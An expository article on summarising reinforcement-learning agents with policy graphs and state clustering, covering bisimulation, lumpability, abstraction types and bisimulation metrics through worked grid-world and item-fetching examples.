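# Abstract policy graphs and state clustering as summaries of how an agent behaves

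## What is a summary that groups an agent's states?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act in an environment and giving it a numerical reward based on the results. Training often produces a neural network that chooses an action based on the agent's situation, but it is hard to tell from the network's weights how the agent behaves. One solution is to sort the situations the agent meets into a small number of groups and draw a policy graph, which shows how the agent moves between groups. Each node represents a set of situations, and each edge is labeled with an action and a probability.

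The formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which a small grid can illustrate. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) uses a grid four cells wide and three high, taken from Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook. Cells are numbered by column and row, so the bottom left-hand corner is (1,1). The cell (2,2) is a wall, which leaves eleven states, one for each cell the agent can occupy. The four actions are up, right, down and left, and a move into the wall or off the edge leaves the agent where it was. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action; on this grid, every move is certain. A reward function gives +1 for entering the top right-hand corner, −1 for entering the cell just below it, and 0 otherwise. Entering either of those cells ends the game, and the agent starts again from (1,1). "Markov" means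 that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy gives one action ("in (1,1), go up"), while a stochastic policy gives probabilities ("in (1,1), go up half the time and right half the time"). One run of the agent produces a trajectory, the sequence of its states and actions. For example, the agent might go up from (1,1) and (1,2), then right from (1,3), (2,3) and (3,3) into the winning corner. Vidyasagar (2023) notes in *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* that the number of deterministic policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Even a small board with four actions and nine cells where the agent has a choice therefore allows 262,144 deterministic policies.

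To compare policies one needs a measure of how well each does. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. The value function V(s) is the expected sum of discounted rewards when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy, and it satisfies

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′),

where r(s) is the expected immediate reward and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Abel sets γ at 0.99. If the count stops when the game ends, (3,3), one move from the winning corner, has a value of 1, and the start, five moves away, has 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. With γ at 0.5 the start would be worth only 0.06.

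### Why a fixed policy leaves a Markov chain

A Markov chain moves from state to state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and no one chooses the moves. Snakes and ladders is an example. Vidyasagar works through a small version with a four-sided die. From square 6, the player moves to square 7, to square 8, back to square 1 or to the winning square, each with probability 1/4. A table with a row of these probabilities for each square describes the whole game.

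An MDP has a table like this for each action. Fixing the policy collapses them into one. Under a deterministic policy, the row for state s is simply the row for s in the table of the action that the policy picks there. Under a stochastic policy it is a mixture:

P_π(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over the actions a, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses a in s. An agent that goes up or right from (1,1) on even odds moves to (1,2) with probability 1/2 and to (2,1) with probability 1/2, just as if a die had decided. The actions need not disappear. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) starts from a chain whose states are pairs of a state and an action, and gets the chain on states alone by averaging the actions out.

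A trained agent acting in its environment can therefore be described as a Markov chain, which is a directed graph with probabilities on its edges. This requires a policy that depends only on the current state. An agent with a memory may act differently on two visits to the same cell, in which case the cells alone no longer form a Markov chain.

### From recorded moves to a policy graph

The full chain is far too large to draw for any game of realistic size. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solution, which is to replace the real states with a finite set of simpler descriptions, then estimate from observed behaviour the probability P(s′, a | s) that the agent, in s, takes action a and ends up in s′. The method needs only a record of the agent's actions and the resulting states, not access to its network or reward function.

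A state abstraction is a function that assigns each ground state (a single state of the original environment) to one abstract state (a named set of ground states). In Abel's example, an agent walks down a wide, empty hallway towards the exit. Its sideways position doesn't affect what it should do, so all the cells at the same distance from the exit can share an abstract state.

Suppose a trained agent plays ten games on the four-by-three board. In five games, it goes up the left-hand side and along the top. In the other five, it goes along the bottom to (3,1), up through (3,2) to (3,3), and then right into the corner. Each game takes five moves, so the record contains fifty transitions. The grouping rule puts all cells in the same row together, except the winning corner, which is a separate node. We then count the transitions from each node and divide each count by the number of moves that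 leave that node.

| From | Action | To | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom row | up | Middle row | 10 of 20 | 0.5 |
| Bottom row | right | Bottom row | 10 of 20 | 0.5 |
| Middle row | up | Top row | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| Top row | right | Top row | 10 of 20 | 0.5 |
| Top row | right | Winning corner | 10 of 20 | 0.5 |

These probabilities are averages over the cells in a node, weighted by how often the agent was in each. Half of the moves from the bottom row start in (1,1), where the agent goes right half the time; a quarter start in (2,1), where it always goes right; and a quarter start in (3,1), where it never does. The agent therefore goes right in ½·½ + ¼·1 + ¼·0 = ½ of its moves from the bottom row. Abel's definition of an abstract transition allows any weights that add up to one within a group, so visit frequencies are a valid choice. The agent never enters (4,1), so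 that cell gets no weight and the graph doesn't show what the agent would do there.

Each edge on its own matches the agent's recorded play. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a graph "sound" if every transition with a probability above zero corresponds to at least one decision in the agent's sampled play. But a sequence of edges can describe play that is impossible on the real board. In this graph, the path up, up, right wins in three moves and has a probability of ½ × 1 × ½, or one in four, but the shortest route on the real board takes five moves. The graph also gives a probability of one in four to a single step right followed by a step up, although up from (2,1) leads into the wall. The average length of a game is still correct, at five moves. These errors occur because the bottom-row node combines three cells in which the agent behaves differently,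 and which cell the agent is in depends on where it was before. Abel makes the general point that after grouping, there may be no Markov model that tracks every trajectory of the original process, though a wrong model can still be useful.

Some states can be merged without losing any information about what happens next. In Vidyasagar's snakes and ladders, squares 7 and 8 have identical rows in the transition table, so a player on either square faces the same future. Bisimulation is the formal condition that generalises this case.

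### Selecting examples and aggregating states

A person may want to know why an agent did a particular thing, or how it behaves in general. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, found that most earlier work on explaining agents dealt with single decisions after the event, and proposed "strategy summarization" to describe the whole strategy in advance. Their example is an agent that recommends medical treatment. An explanation of one decision tells a clinician why the agent prescribed a certain drug to a certain patient. A summary shows the treatments it would give to a range of patients, which the clinician needs to know before deciding whether to rely on it.

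Amir and colleagues divide the task into three parts: extracting the states worth showing, representing them in terms that a person understands, and designing an interface for exploring them. The extraction problem has a compact statement. Given a simulator of the agent, choose k pairs of a state and an action, ⟨s₁, a₁⟩ to ⟨s_k, a_k⟩. One criterion is importance, which their HIGHLIGHTS algorithm measures by the gap between the best and the worst action available:

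I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward for taking action a in s and following the policy from then on. On the small board, the cell (3,2) stands next to the losing cell. Going up from there is worth 0.99 and going right is worth −1, a gap of 1.99. At the start the gap is about 0.01, since the worst the agent can do is waste a move. The authors add likelihood (how often the agent meets the state) and coverage, because importance alone may fill a summary with near-copies of one dramatic moment. In practice a bare state tells a viewer little, and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) gives the definition in terms of k short trajectories, each a fixed number of consecutive states with their actions.

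If k is one, HIGHLIGHTS would show this agent in (3,2), going up past the losing cell. That example shows the danger, but a viewer could not learn from it that half the games never pass through (3,2). The graph by rows accounts for all fifty moves but hides the danger, because its middle-row node groups (3,2) with the harmless (1,2) under the single entry "up, always".

The framework of Amir and colleagues uses grouping to prepare for the extraction step. For the representation, they ask which raw states can be treated as the same from the user's point of view. For a search-and-rescue robot, experts might reduce many sensor readings to the current map and the likelihood of collapse in each area. The extraction step would then choose from this smaller set of states. A policy graph instead shows the person the groups themselves, without selecting among them.

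Later surveys classify selected examples of behaviour separately from graphs. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of moves or a single action) and by how they explain it. Selected examples come under "policy summary", with 13 works that show sequences and 8 that show critical states. Graphs come under "surrogate model", a readable stand-in for an opaque policy, with nine works, five of which build their nodes by computing abstract states. Both kinds of work summarise a policy, but the separation reflects a difference in how they can mislead. A clip shows the agent's actual behaviour, so it can mislead only through what it leaves out, whereas a surrogate model may be wrong about any state it covers.

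### Where the methods differ

In an earlier survey with the same title, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Milani and colleagues treat clusters and abstract states as a separate class. In their view, the advantage is that people need to understand only the similarity measure and the model that summarises the policy. That is still a good deal to understand, because the similarity measure rests on choices that differ between methods: what represents a state, what makes two states alike, and how many groups to keep.

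A grouping method can represent a state by its raw features, by yes-or-no predicates that a person has written, as part of a whole trajectory, or by the activations of the agent's network at that moment. The semi-aggregated MDP (SAMDP) of Zahavy, Baram and Mannor starts from activations. The choice of representation largely determines how readable the result is. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that a person can immediately interpret nodes built from hand-written predicates, whereas a decision tree that learns its own thresholds may separate "sugar high" from "sugar low" at an arbitrary value.

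Which cells count as alike is a separate choice, and changing it gives a different graph of the same fifty moves. The rule above grouped cells by row. Suppose we instead group them by the agent's action. Then (1,2), (3,1) and (3,2) form an "always up" node, (2,1), (1,3), (2,3) and (3,3) form an "always right" node, and the start stands alone. There are still three nodes besides the winning corner, but a reader can now name the agent's action in every cell it visits except the first. The row graph left the reader guessing at even odds throughout the bottom row. However, (2,1), next to the start, now shares a node with (3,3), next to the goal, so the graph no longer shows progress across the board. Topin and Veloso's abstract policy graph (APG), from *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), takes a related approach, splitting states on the features that matter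 to how the agent acts.

Grouping the whole board into a single node would give "right 60 per cent, up 40 per cent", which is accurate but almost useless. Nine nodes, one for each cell the agent visits, would reproduce the original chain with every probability correct, which is fine for a toy example. But the example in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, in which several agents have a fire to fight, already has 63 reachable states and 577 transitions, and few people could take in a drawing with 577 arrows. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues treat this conflict between reliability and ease of understanding as a general one. They say that the most reliable explanation of a complex model would be a detailed breakdown of its code, while the easiest one to follow might be so simple that it misleads.

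## When can states be merged without losing anything?

Squares 7 and 8 in the small game of snakes and ladders can share a node because their rows in the transition table are identical. That test is stricter than necessary, because two squares can lead to different squares and still have the same future if those next squares have the same future as each other. Bisimulation extends this idea to all later steps. Milner and Park developed it for systems without probabilities in the late 1970s and early 1980s, according to *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023). Dean and Givan used a probabilistic version to shrink MDPs before solving them in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997), and in 2003 Givan, Dean and Greig published the treatment that later work usually cites.

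Take any division of the ground states into groups. It is a bisimulation if every two states s and t in the same group satisfy, for every action a,

R(s, a) = R(t, a), and

Σ P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | t, a) for every group C,

where R is the expected immediate reward and each sum runs over the states s′ in C. Merged states must therefore pay the same reward and have the same total chance of leading into each group. Which member of the group the agent lands in may differ.

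Abel's wide hallway passes this test when the cells at each distance from the exit form a group. Wherever the agent stands in a row, a step forward leads to the next row and a step sideways stays in the same row. But when the four-by-three board was grouped by rows, the probabilities in the graph depended on how often the agent had been in each cell. Under a bisimulation, how often the agent visits each cell doesn't affect the result, because every member of a group gives the same numbers and any one can represent the rest.

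Putting every state in its own group always gives a bisimulation, but it doesn't reduce the number of states. The useful bisimulation is the coarsest one, which has the fewest groups. Dean and Givan proved that there is exactly one coarsest bisimulation and gave a procedure for finding it.

### Splitting groups until they are stable

The procedure, called partition refinement, starts with groups that are too large and cuts them up:

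1. Put two states in the same group if they have the same immediate reward for every action.
2. Choose a group C, a group B (which may be C itself) and an action a. For each state in C, add up the probabilities of moving into B under a.
3. If all the totals are equal, C is "stable" with respect to B and a, so leave it alone. Otherwise replace C with smaller groups, one for each distinct total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every group is stable with respect to every group and every action.

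The procedure never has to undo a split. Suppose p and q are both in C but have different total probabilities of reaching B. Later splits may divide B, but p and q could end up in the same group only if they had the same probability of reaching each piece, which would make their totals for B equal. The procedure therefore produces the same final groups regardless of the order of the splits. Each split adds at least one group, so there can't be more splits than final groups, and Dean and Givan show that the number of stability checks grows with the square of the number of final groups.

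Their small example has three yes-or-no variables, A, B and C, giving eight states. The reward is 1 if A is true and 0 otherwise, which gives two initial groups. When A is false, the chance that it becomes true depends on B, so the group "A false" splits into "A false, B true" and "A false, B false". The three resulting groups are stable. C affects neither the reward nor the future of A or B, so it drops out of the model. The smaller MDP has three states instead of eight, and solving it exactly gives an exact solution of the original.

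A procedure that takes less computation may split a group into more pieces than step 3 requires. Dean and Givan show that the only drawback is a larger model. The solutions are still optimal, which isn't guaranteed if the procedure splits groups too little.

They also found that computing the coarsest bisimulation is NP-hard when logical formulas over the variables describe the groups, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The hard part is keeping the formulas in their simplest form. This matters for summaries meant for people, because a person reading a policy graph needs short descriptions, even though a program can work with long ones.

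### Five abstractions, from finest to coarsest

Someone who only wants to find the best policy can often merge more states than bisimulation allows. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, Li, Walsh and Littman (2006) sorted the many earlier proposals into five types. The table lists them from finest to coarsest, with an example of what each adds. In it, φ (phi) is the function that assigns ground states to abstract states, Q is the value of an action, and an asterisk means "optimal".

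| Abstraction | What it preserves | Two states it can merge that the row above keeps apart |
|---|---|---|
| φ_model | Rewards and the probability of moving to each group, for every action | (finest of the five) |
| φ_Qπ | The value of every action under every policy | One leads to a room worth 1; the other leads on even odds to a room worth 0 or a room worth 2 |
| φ_Q* | The value of every action, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | One leads to a room with two good buttons; the other to a room with one good button and one bad |
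| φ_a* | The best action and its value | A useless action costs 1 in one state and 5 in the other |
| φ_π* | The best action only | The best action is the same, but one state is closer to the goal |

φ_model is bisimulation under another name, as the survey *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) points out. At the other end, φ_π* covers the condition that Jong and Stone (2005) proposed in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, where they looked for features that a learned policy could ignore and then ignored them in similar environments.

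*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, describes a grid world that shows how much each type can compress. Besides its two coordinates, each state has a colour and a counter, both running from 0 to d − 1, so there are d² versions of every cell. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that rises with the current colour. Another advances the counter, always with a penalty of 1. Neither helps the agent reach the goal. φ_Q* drops the counter but has to keep the colour, because the penalty for changing the colour depends on it. φ_a* drops both, since an optimal agent never incurs that penalty. φ_π* also drops the vertical coordinate and keeps only the horizontal one.

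The last type, φ_π*, merges too many states for planning. Walsh and colleagues report that the best policy for the merged model is also the best for the original under the other four types, but may not be under φ_π*. Suppose an agent can choose between two doors. The left door leads to a room with a box containing a reward of 10. The right door gives a reward of 1 on entry and leads to a room with a box containing 1. Opening the box is the best action in both rooms, so φ_π* merges them, and with equal weights the merged room is worth 5.5. In the merged model the right door is worth 6.5 and the left 5.5, so a planner using it takes the right door. In the real environment the right door is worth 2 and the left door 10. φ_a* would have kept the rooms separate because their values differ.

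Q-learning, which learns from experience by updating its estimates of action values after each move without building a model, converges to an optimal policy under φ_model, φ_Qπ and φ_Q*. Under φ_a*, the estimates may never converge unless the agent follows a fixed policy while it learns, but choosing the highest-valued action is still optimal. Under φ_π*, the estimates can converge to values that lead to a suboptimal policy.

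The optimal policy still exists under φ_π*, since each node has one correct action, and Walsh and colleagues note that methods which search directly among policies may still find it. Methods that work out values for the merged states, whether from a model or from experience, can go wrong. This failure also matters to someone summarising a trained agent, even though they already have the policy. The planner fails because the merged model has the wrong probabilities for what follows each action, and a person who traces paths through a policy graph relies on the same probabilities.

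### Lumpability and the fixed policy

Planning and summarising differ in another respect. A planner has to consider every action, while a summary describes an agent that has already settled on a policy. Castro made this point about bisimulation in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019). Its strong guarantees come from a kind of pessimism, because two states must match even under terrible actions that no sensible agent would take. His alternative, on-policy or π-bisimulation, keeps the two conditions but averages both over the agent's own choices. Merged states must have the same expected reward under the policy, and

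Σ P_π(s′ | s) = Σ P_π(s′ | t) for every group C,

where P_π is the transition table of the Markov chain that remains once the policy is fixed.

The condition on P_π is much older than reinforcement learning. Kemeny and Snell, in their 1960 textbook *Finite Markov Chains*, called a chain "lumpable" for a given grouping if the sequence of groups is itself a Markov chain, with the same probabilities wherever the original chain starts. The test for lumpability is the equation above, which requires all states in a group to have the same total probability of moving into each group. Dean and Givan note that their condition is closely related to lumpability.

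If s and t share a group but have different totals for C, the same edge has a different probability depending on which of them the chain starts in, so no single number is right for both. If the totals are equal for all members of each group, the chain's history can't improve a prediction of the next group. History could help only by indicating which member of the current group the chain is in, and the probabilities for the next group are the same for every member.

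Grouping the cells of the four-by-three board by row fails the test because cells in the bottom row have different chances of leading to the middle row. As a result, the graph contains an impossible three-move win.

*A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) explains why neither bisimilarity nor π-bisimilarity implies the other. Two states that offer exactly the same options behave differently if the policy picks a rewarding action in one and an unrewarding action in the other. Two states that offer different options can still produce the same results if the policy's choices balance out the differences.

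The first of these mismatches can occur only if the policy can distinguish the merged states. In *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026) study policies that choose actions from observations. Their exact abstractions can merge two states only if both produce the same observation, so the policy must act the same way in both. They show that an exact abstraction of the environment then stays exact once the policy is fixed, but they call exactness a strong requirement that many abstractions don't meet.

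### Why a summary of behaviour needs action labels

Lumpability alone is trivial to achieve. If every state is put in one group, each state moves into that group with probability 1, so the grouping passes the test but the graph is useless. Refinement avoids this only because step 1 separates states that differ in some immediate label, so the final groups depend on the choice of label. Planning needs rewards as labels. With reward labels, two states are identical under π-bisimulation if the agent expects to collect the same reward at every step from both (*Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation*, 2022).

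On the four-by-three board, that leads to some strange company. Both of the agent's routes take five moves, and only the last move of each pays anything. If we refine the agent's chain with reward labels, the eight cells in which it acts fall into five groups, according to the number of moves left:

| Moves left | Cells merged |
|---|---|
| 5 | (1,1) |
| 4 | (1,2) and (2,1) |
| 3 | (1,3) and (3,1) |
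| 2 | (2,3) and (3,2) |
| 1 | (3,3) |

This is an exact π-bisimulation, and it gives the correct value of every cell. But it merges (2,3), where the agent goes right along the safe top row, with (3,2), where it goes up beside the losing cell. A reader would learn that the agent always wins in five moves, but not which route it takes.

If we label states with the agent's actions instead, we start with the groups "always up" and "always right" from the previous section, with (1,1) on its own. Refinement then separates all eight cells. Along the top, for example, (1,3) leads to (2,3), then (3,3), then the winning corner, so no two of these cells have the same future. However, action labels don't always give the finer grouping. An agent that walks forever in one direction around a circular corridor with irregularly spaced coins needs only one node to describe its actions but several to describe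 its rewards.

A policy graph has actions on its edges, so the exact condition for it combines the choice of action with the result:

π(a | s) Σ P(s′ | s, a) = π(a | t) Σ P(s′ | t, a) for every action a and every group C.

Summing these equations over all groups gives π(a | s) = π(a | t), so merged states must have the same action probabilities as well as the same destinations. The equations don't involve rewards.

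Other researchers have replaced rewards with actions for a different reason, to help a policy generalize to environments the agent has not seen. *Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) starts from a measure of how far two states are from being π-bisimilar and replaces the difference in rewards with the difference between the optimal policies' choices in the two states. It still compares where the states lead, on the grounds that similarity should reflect long-term behaviour as well as the immediate action.

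### An agent that fetches an item

An agent works along a line of four positions. It walks right from position 1 with nothing in its hands, picks up an item on reaching position 4, walks back to the left, and puts the item down on reaching position 1. Another item is then waiting at position 4, and the agent sets off again. We can write E for empty-handed and C for carrying, followed by the position. There are six states:

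| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | right | E2 |
| E2 | right | E3 |
| E3 | right | C4 |
| C4 | left | C3 |
| C3 | left | C2 |
| C2 | left | E1 |

The agent repeats the actions R R R L L L indefinitely. The environment and the policy are both deterministic, and one sentence is enough to describe the behaviour.

Refinement with action labels begins with two groups, the empty-handed states {E1, E2, E3} and the carrying states {C4, C3, C2}. E3 splits off because it is the only empty-handed state that moves into the carrying group, and C2 splits off because it is the only carrying state that moves into the empty-handed group. E1 and E2 then separate because only E2 leads to E3, and C4 and C3 separate because only C3 leads to C2. Each of the six states is now in its own group, so the lossless summary is the original chain.

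Reward labels don't help. Suppose the agent receives 1 for each delivery, so that only the move out of C2 earns a reward. C2 starts out separate, then C3 splits off because it leads to C2, then C4 because it leads to C3, and so on round the cycle. Of the five abstractions in the table, only the coarsest, φ_π*, compresses this example. It merges the states with the same best action, leaving two groups. φ_a* keeps all six states apart because, with a discount factor below 1, the value of a state depends on how many moves remain before the next delivery, and that number is different in each state. The three finer types must therefore keep them apart too.

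Perhaps bisimulation is too strict a test. *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Panangaden and Precup, 2009) compares it with trace equivalence, under which two states are equivalent if, for any given sequence of actions, every sequence of observations has the same probability from both. The corresponding test for a summary of behaviour would be whether every sequence of the agent's own actions has the same probability from both states. This can be a weaker requirement. For example, an agent might turn left from one state and then toss a coin to choose between X and Y, but toss the coin before turning left from another. The action sequences have the same probabilities, but the two states are not bisimilar because they lead to different intermediate states. Merging them would still leave every prediction about the agent's actions correct.

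The fetching agent fails even this weaker test. Its next six actions are R R R L L L from E1, R R L L L R from E2, and R L L L R R from E3. From the three carrying states, its next three actions are L L L, L L R, and L R R. All six sequences are different, so any graph with fewer than six nodes must predict some of them incorrectly.

#### Grouping by position

Suppose we ignore what the agent is carrying and group the states by position. Positions 1 and 4 contain one state each. Position 2 contains E2, where the agent goes right, and C2, where it goes left, and the agent visits the two equally often. Position 3 is the same, with E3 and C3. This gives the following graph:

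| From | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | to 2, probability 1 | never |
| Position 2 | to 3, probability ½ | to 1, probability ½ |
| Position 3 | to 4, probability ½ | to 2, probability ½ |
| Position 4 | never | to 3, probability 1 |

It looks like a random walk, so a reader would think the agent wanders aimlessly and turns around only when it reaches an end.

Fidelity is the share of moves on which the action read off the summary matches the agent's action. In one cycle of six moves, the reader is correct at positions 1 and 4. The other four moves start from positions 2 and 3, where a reader who always answers "right" or always answers "left" is correct twice, and one who tosses a coin is correct twice on average. Fidelity is therefore (1 + 1 + 2)/6 = 4/6.

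Now count how often the agent reaches the item. An outing begins when the agent leaves position 1 and ends when it next returns there. Let h₂ and h₃ be the probabilities, according to the graph, of reaching position 4 before position 1 when starting from positions 2 and 3. From position 2, half the moves end the outing in failure and half lead to position 3. From position 3, half the moves reach the item and half lead back to position 2. So

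h₂ = ½ · 0 + ½ · h₃ and h₃ = ½ · 1 + ½ · h₂.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives h₂ = ¼ + ¼h₂, so h₂ = 1/3. Every outing starts with a move to position 2, so the agent in the graph reaches the item on one outing in three, while the real agent reaches it every time. The graph gives the real agent's route, 1-2-3-4-3-2-1, a probability of ½ · ½ · ½ · ½ = 1/16.

Some averages are still correct. An outing in the graph lasts six moves on average, which is the true length. The average number of arrivals at position 4 is also correct, at one per outing. Only a third of outings in the graph reach position 4, but those that do include three arrivals on average, because each time the agent leaves position 4 it has a 2/3 chance of returning before it goes home. Checking the graph only against averages like these would not reveal the error.

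#### Grouping by what the agent carries

Grouping the states by whether the agent is carrying the item leaves two nodes. The agent always goes right in the empty-handed node and left in the carrying node. The graph predicts the agent's action correctly on all six moves, so fidelity is 100 per cent. It is also smaller than the graph that groups states by position, and far easier to explain.

But the edge probabilities are still averages over the states in each node. Of the three empty-handed states, E1 and E2 lead to another empty-handed state and E3 leads to a carrying state, so the agent in the graph stays empty-handed with probability 2/3 and picks up the item with probability 1/3. In the carrying node, it keeps the item with probability 2/3 and puts it down with probability 1/3. The graph therefore gives the agent a 1/3 chance of picking up the item on its first step from position 1, even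 though the item is three steps away.

Now try to predict the action three steps ahead. In the cycle R R R L L L, the action three steps later is always the opposite of the current one. For the graph to give the opposite action, it has to switch nodes an odd number of times in three moves. It can switch exactly once, on any of the three moves, or on all three:

3 · (1/3) · (2/3)² + (1/3)³ = 12/27 + 1/27 = 13/27.

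The graph gives the correct action a probability of 13/27, or about 0.48, which is slightly worse than tossing a coin.

The graph by position does better at this, although its fidelity is much lower, so fidelity ranks the two graphs in the wrong order here. Starting from position 1, after three moves it puts the agent at position 2 with probability ¾ and at position 4 with probability ¼. The real agent is then about to go left, and the graph gives that action a probability of ¾ · ½ + ¼ · 1 = 5/8. By symmetry, starting from position 4 also gives 5/8. At position 2 the graph must make the same prediction for E2 and C2, but the correct action three moves later is left for E2 and right for C2. The probabilities it gives to the two correct actions therefore add up to 1 and average ½. The same is true of position 3. Over the whole cycle the average is (2 · 5/8 + 4 · ½)/6 = 13/24, or about 0.54,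 so neither graph is much use three steps ahead.

| Grouping | Nodes | Fidelity | Outings that reach the item | Correct action three steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the exact summary) | 6 | 6/6 | all | 1 |
| By position | 4 | 4/6 | 1/3 | 13/24 |
| By carrying | 2 | 6/6 | all | 13/27 |

The two carrying groups are the same groups that refinement started with. If the agent has one fixed action in each state, sorting the states by action guarantees perfect fidelity before the procedure examines any transitions. Every later split only separates states that lead to different places. Fidelity measures whether merged states share an action, not where they lead, so a grouping can score 100 per cent and still fail the transition half of the test for exact merging.

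Whether that matters depends on what the reader wants to know. "Right when empty-handed, left when carrying" is a correct and complete rule for choosing the agent's next action, and it may be all that someone who can see the agent's hands needs. But a reader who uses the probabilities on the edges to work out how long a trip takes, or where the agent will be a few moves from now, can get wrong answers.

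The exact test is demanding even in an example this small, and tiny differences are enough to prevent a merge. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* (2024) calls bisimulation a rigid concept because rewards and probabilities must match exactly. If an agent in Abel's hallway goes forward 98 per cent of the time from one cell and 97 per cent of the time from its neighbour, the exact test for a policy graph separates them. Probabilities estimated from recorded play will rarely match exactly, even when the true ones do. Anyone working from such records therefore has to merge states that are only similar, and needs a measure of the distance between them. Allowing approximate matches also makes the smallest model harder to find. Even-Dar and Mansour proved in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the smallest approximately equivalent MDP is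 NP-hard, although they could check in polynomial time whether two MDPs are exactly equivalent.

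## How much can go wrong when merged states are only similar?

A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no merging test with a distance between states, which is zero when two states pass the test and small when they nearly pass. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup developed the standard version in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2012), having first presented it in 2004.

### A distance between states

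With rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1, the distance between states s and t is

d(s, t) = max { |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, a)) },

where the maximum runs over the actions a. The first term is the difference in immediate reward. In the second term, W is the transport distance between the two sets of next-state probabilities. Ferns and colleagues also multiply the reward term by a constant, for which 1 − γ is the natural choice, to keep every distance between 0 and 1. Leaving the constant out, as here, puts distances in the same units as values.

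The transport distance W is the least total movement needed to turn the probability distribution over the states that follow s into the one over the states that follow t. Moving probability p from x to y adds p × d(x, y) to the total. Suppose s leads to x with probability 0.6 and to y with probability 0.4, while t leads to each with probability 0.5. The best plan moves 0.1 from x to y, so W is 0.2 if x and y are 2 apart and 0 if they are bisimilar. Total variation is a simpler measure, equal to the share of the probability that has to move, however far it goes. Computed over individual next states, it is 0.1 in both cases.

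The definition of d is circular, because the shipping costs are themselves distances. Ferns and colleagues start with every distance at zero and apply the formula repeatedly until the distances settle. On their scale from 0 to 1, the error after n rounds is at most γⁿ. At a discount factor of 0.99, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes 459 rounds, and each round requires solving a shipping problem for every action and pair of states. This limits the calculation to small environments, although *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012), by the same researchers, extends the definition to continuous state spaces.

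They also tried a faster version based on total variation between groups of bisimilar states. On a grid of 25 cells, it ran 100 to 10,000 times faster than the transport version and gave similar results at low discount factors. But at a high discount factor, it jumped from merging nothing to merging everything as the tolerance rose, skipping the intermediate levels needed for a graph of moderate size.

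A small distance guarantees a small difference in value. To see why, suppose that the values of any two next states x and y differ by no more than d(x, y). A shipping plan turns the next-state probabilities of s into those of t, and each unit that goes from x to y changes the expected future value by at most d(x, y). The expected future values therefore differ by at most the cost of the plan. After adding the difference in reward, the value of every action differs between s and t by at most d(s, t), and so does the value of the best action. The starting assumption holds for an agent that looks zero steps ahead, since every value is then 0, and the argument carries it from each number of steps to the next. The result is

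|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t),

where V* is the value under an optimal policy.

The converse is false. Two states can have the same value and still be far apart because a bad action costs more in one than in the other. Castro's on-policy metric, published in 2020 in the same paper as his π-bisimulation, removes the maximum over actions and compares what happens under the agent's own policy:

d_π(s, t) = |R_π(s) − R_π(t)| + γ W(P_π(· | s), P_π(· | t)),

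with d_π now supplying the shipping costs. The same argument shows that the values of s and t under the policy differ by at most d_π(s, t).

The exact test separated two cells of the hallway because the agent goes forward 98 per cent of the time from one and 97 per cent from the other. Suppose it otherwise stands still, the rewards are equal, and the two cells ahead are equivalent. The optimal transport plan moves 0.97 of the probability between the cells ahead, which are at distance zero, 0.02 between the two original cells, and 0.01 from a cell ahead to an original cell. If the distance for that last move is D, then the distance between the two original cells satisfies d_π = 0.99(0.02 d_π + 0.01 D), so d_π is about D/100. This is small enough that few people would object to merging them.

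The on-policy metric still compares rewards, so cells (2,3) and (3,2) of the four-by-three board remain at distance zero. A metric for a policy graph also has to include differences in the agent's actions.

### Chains of similar states

Unlike bisimilarity, being "within ε" isn't transitive, so s can be within ε of t, and t within ε of u, even when s and u are more than ε apart. For example, the agent's chance of going forward might fall by one percentage point from each cell to the next along 51 cells in the hallway, from 98 per cent to 48 per cent. A rule that merges any two cells within one point of each other will link all 51 into a single node. If the agent visits the cells equally often, the edge out of that node will show a 73 per cent chance of going forward, which is 25 points too low for the first cell and 25 points too high for the last.

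The bisimulation metric satisfies the triangle inequality, so if each state in a chain is within ε of the next, the ends of a chain with n links can be as much as nε apart, but no more. Ferns and colleagues avoid long chains by picking seed states and putting in each cluster only states within ε of its seed, so no two members are more than 2ε apart. Another option is to require every pair of states in a cluster to be within ε of each other.

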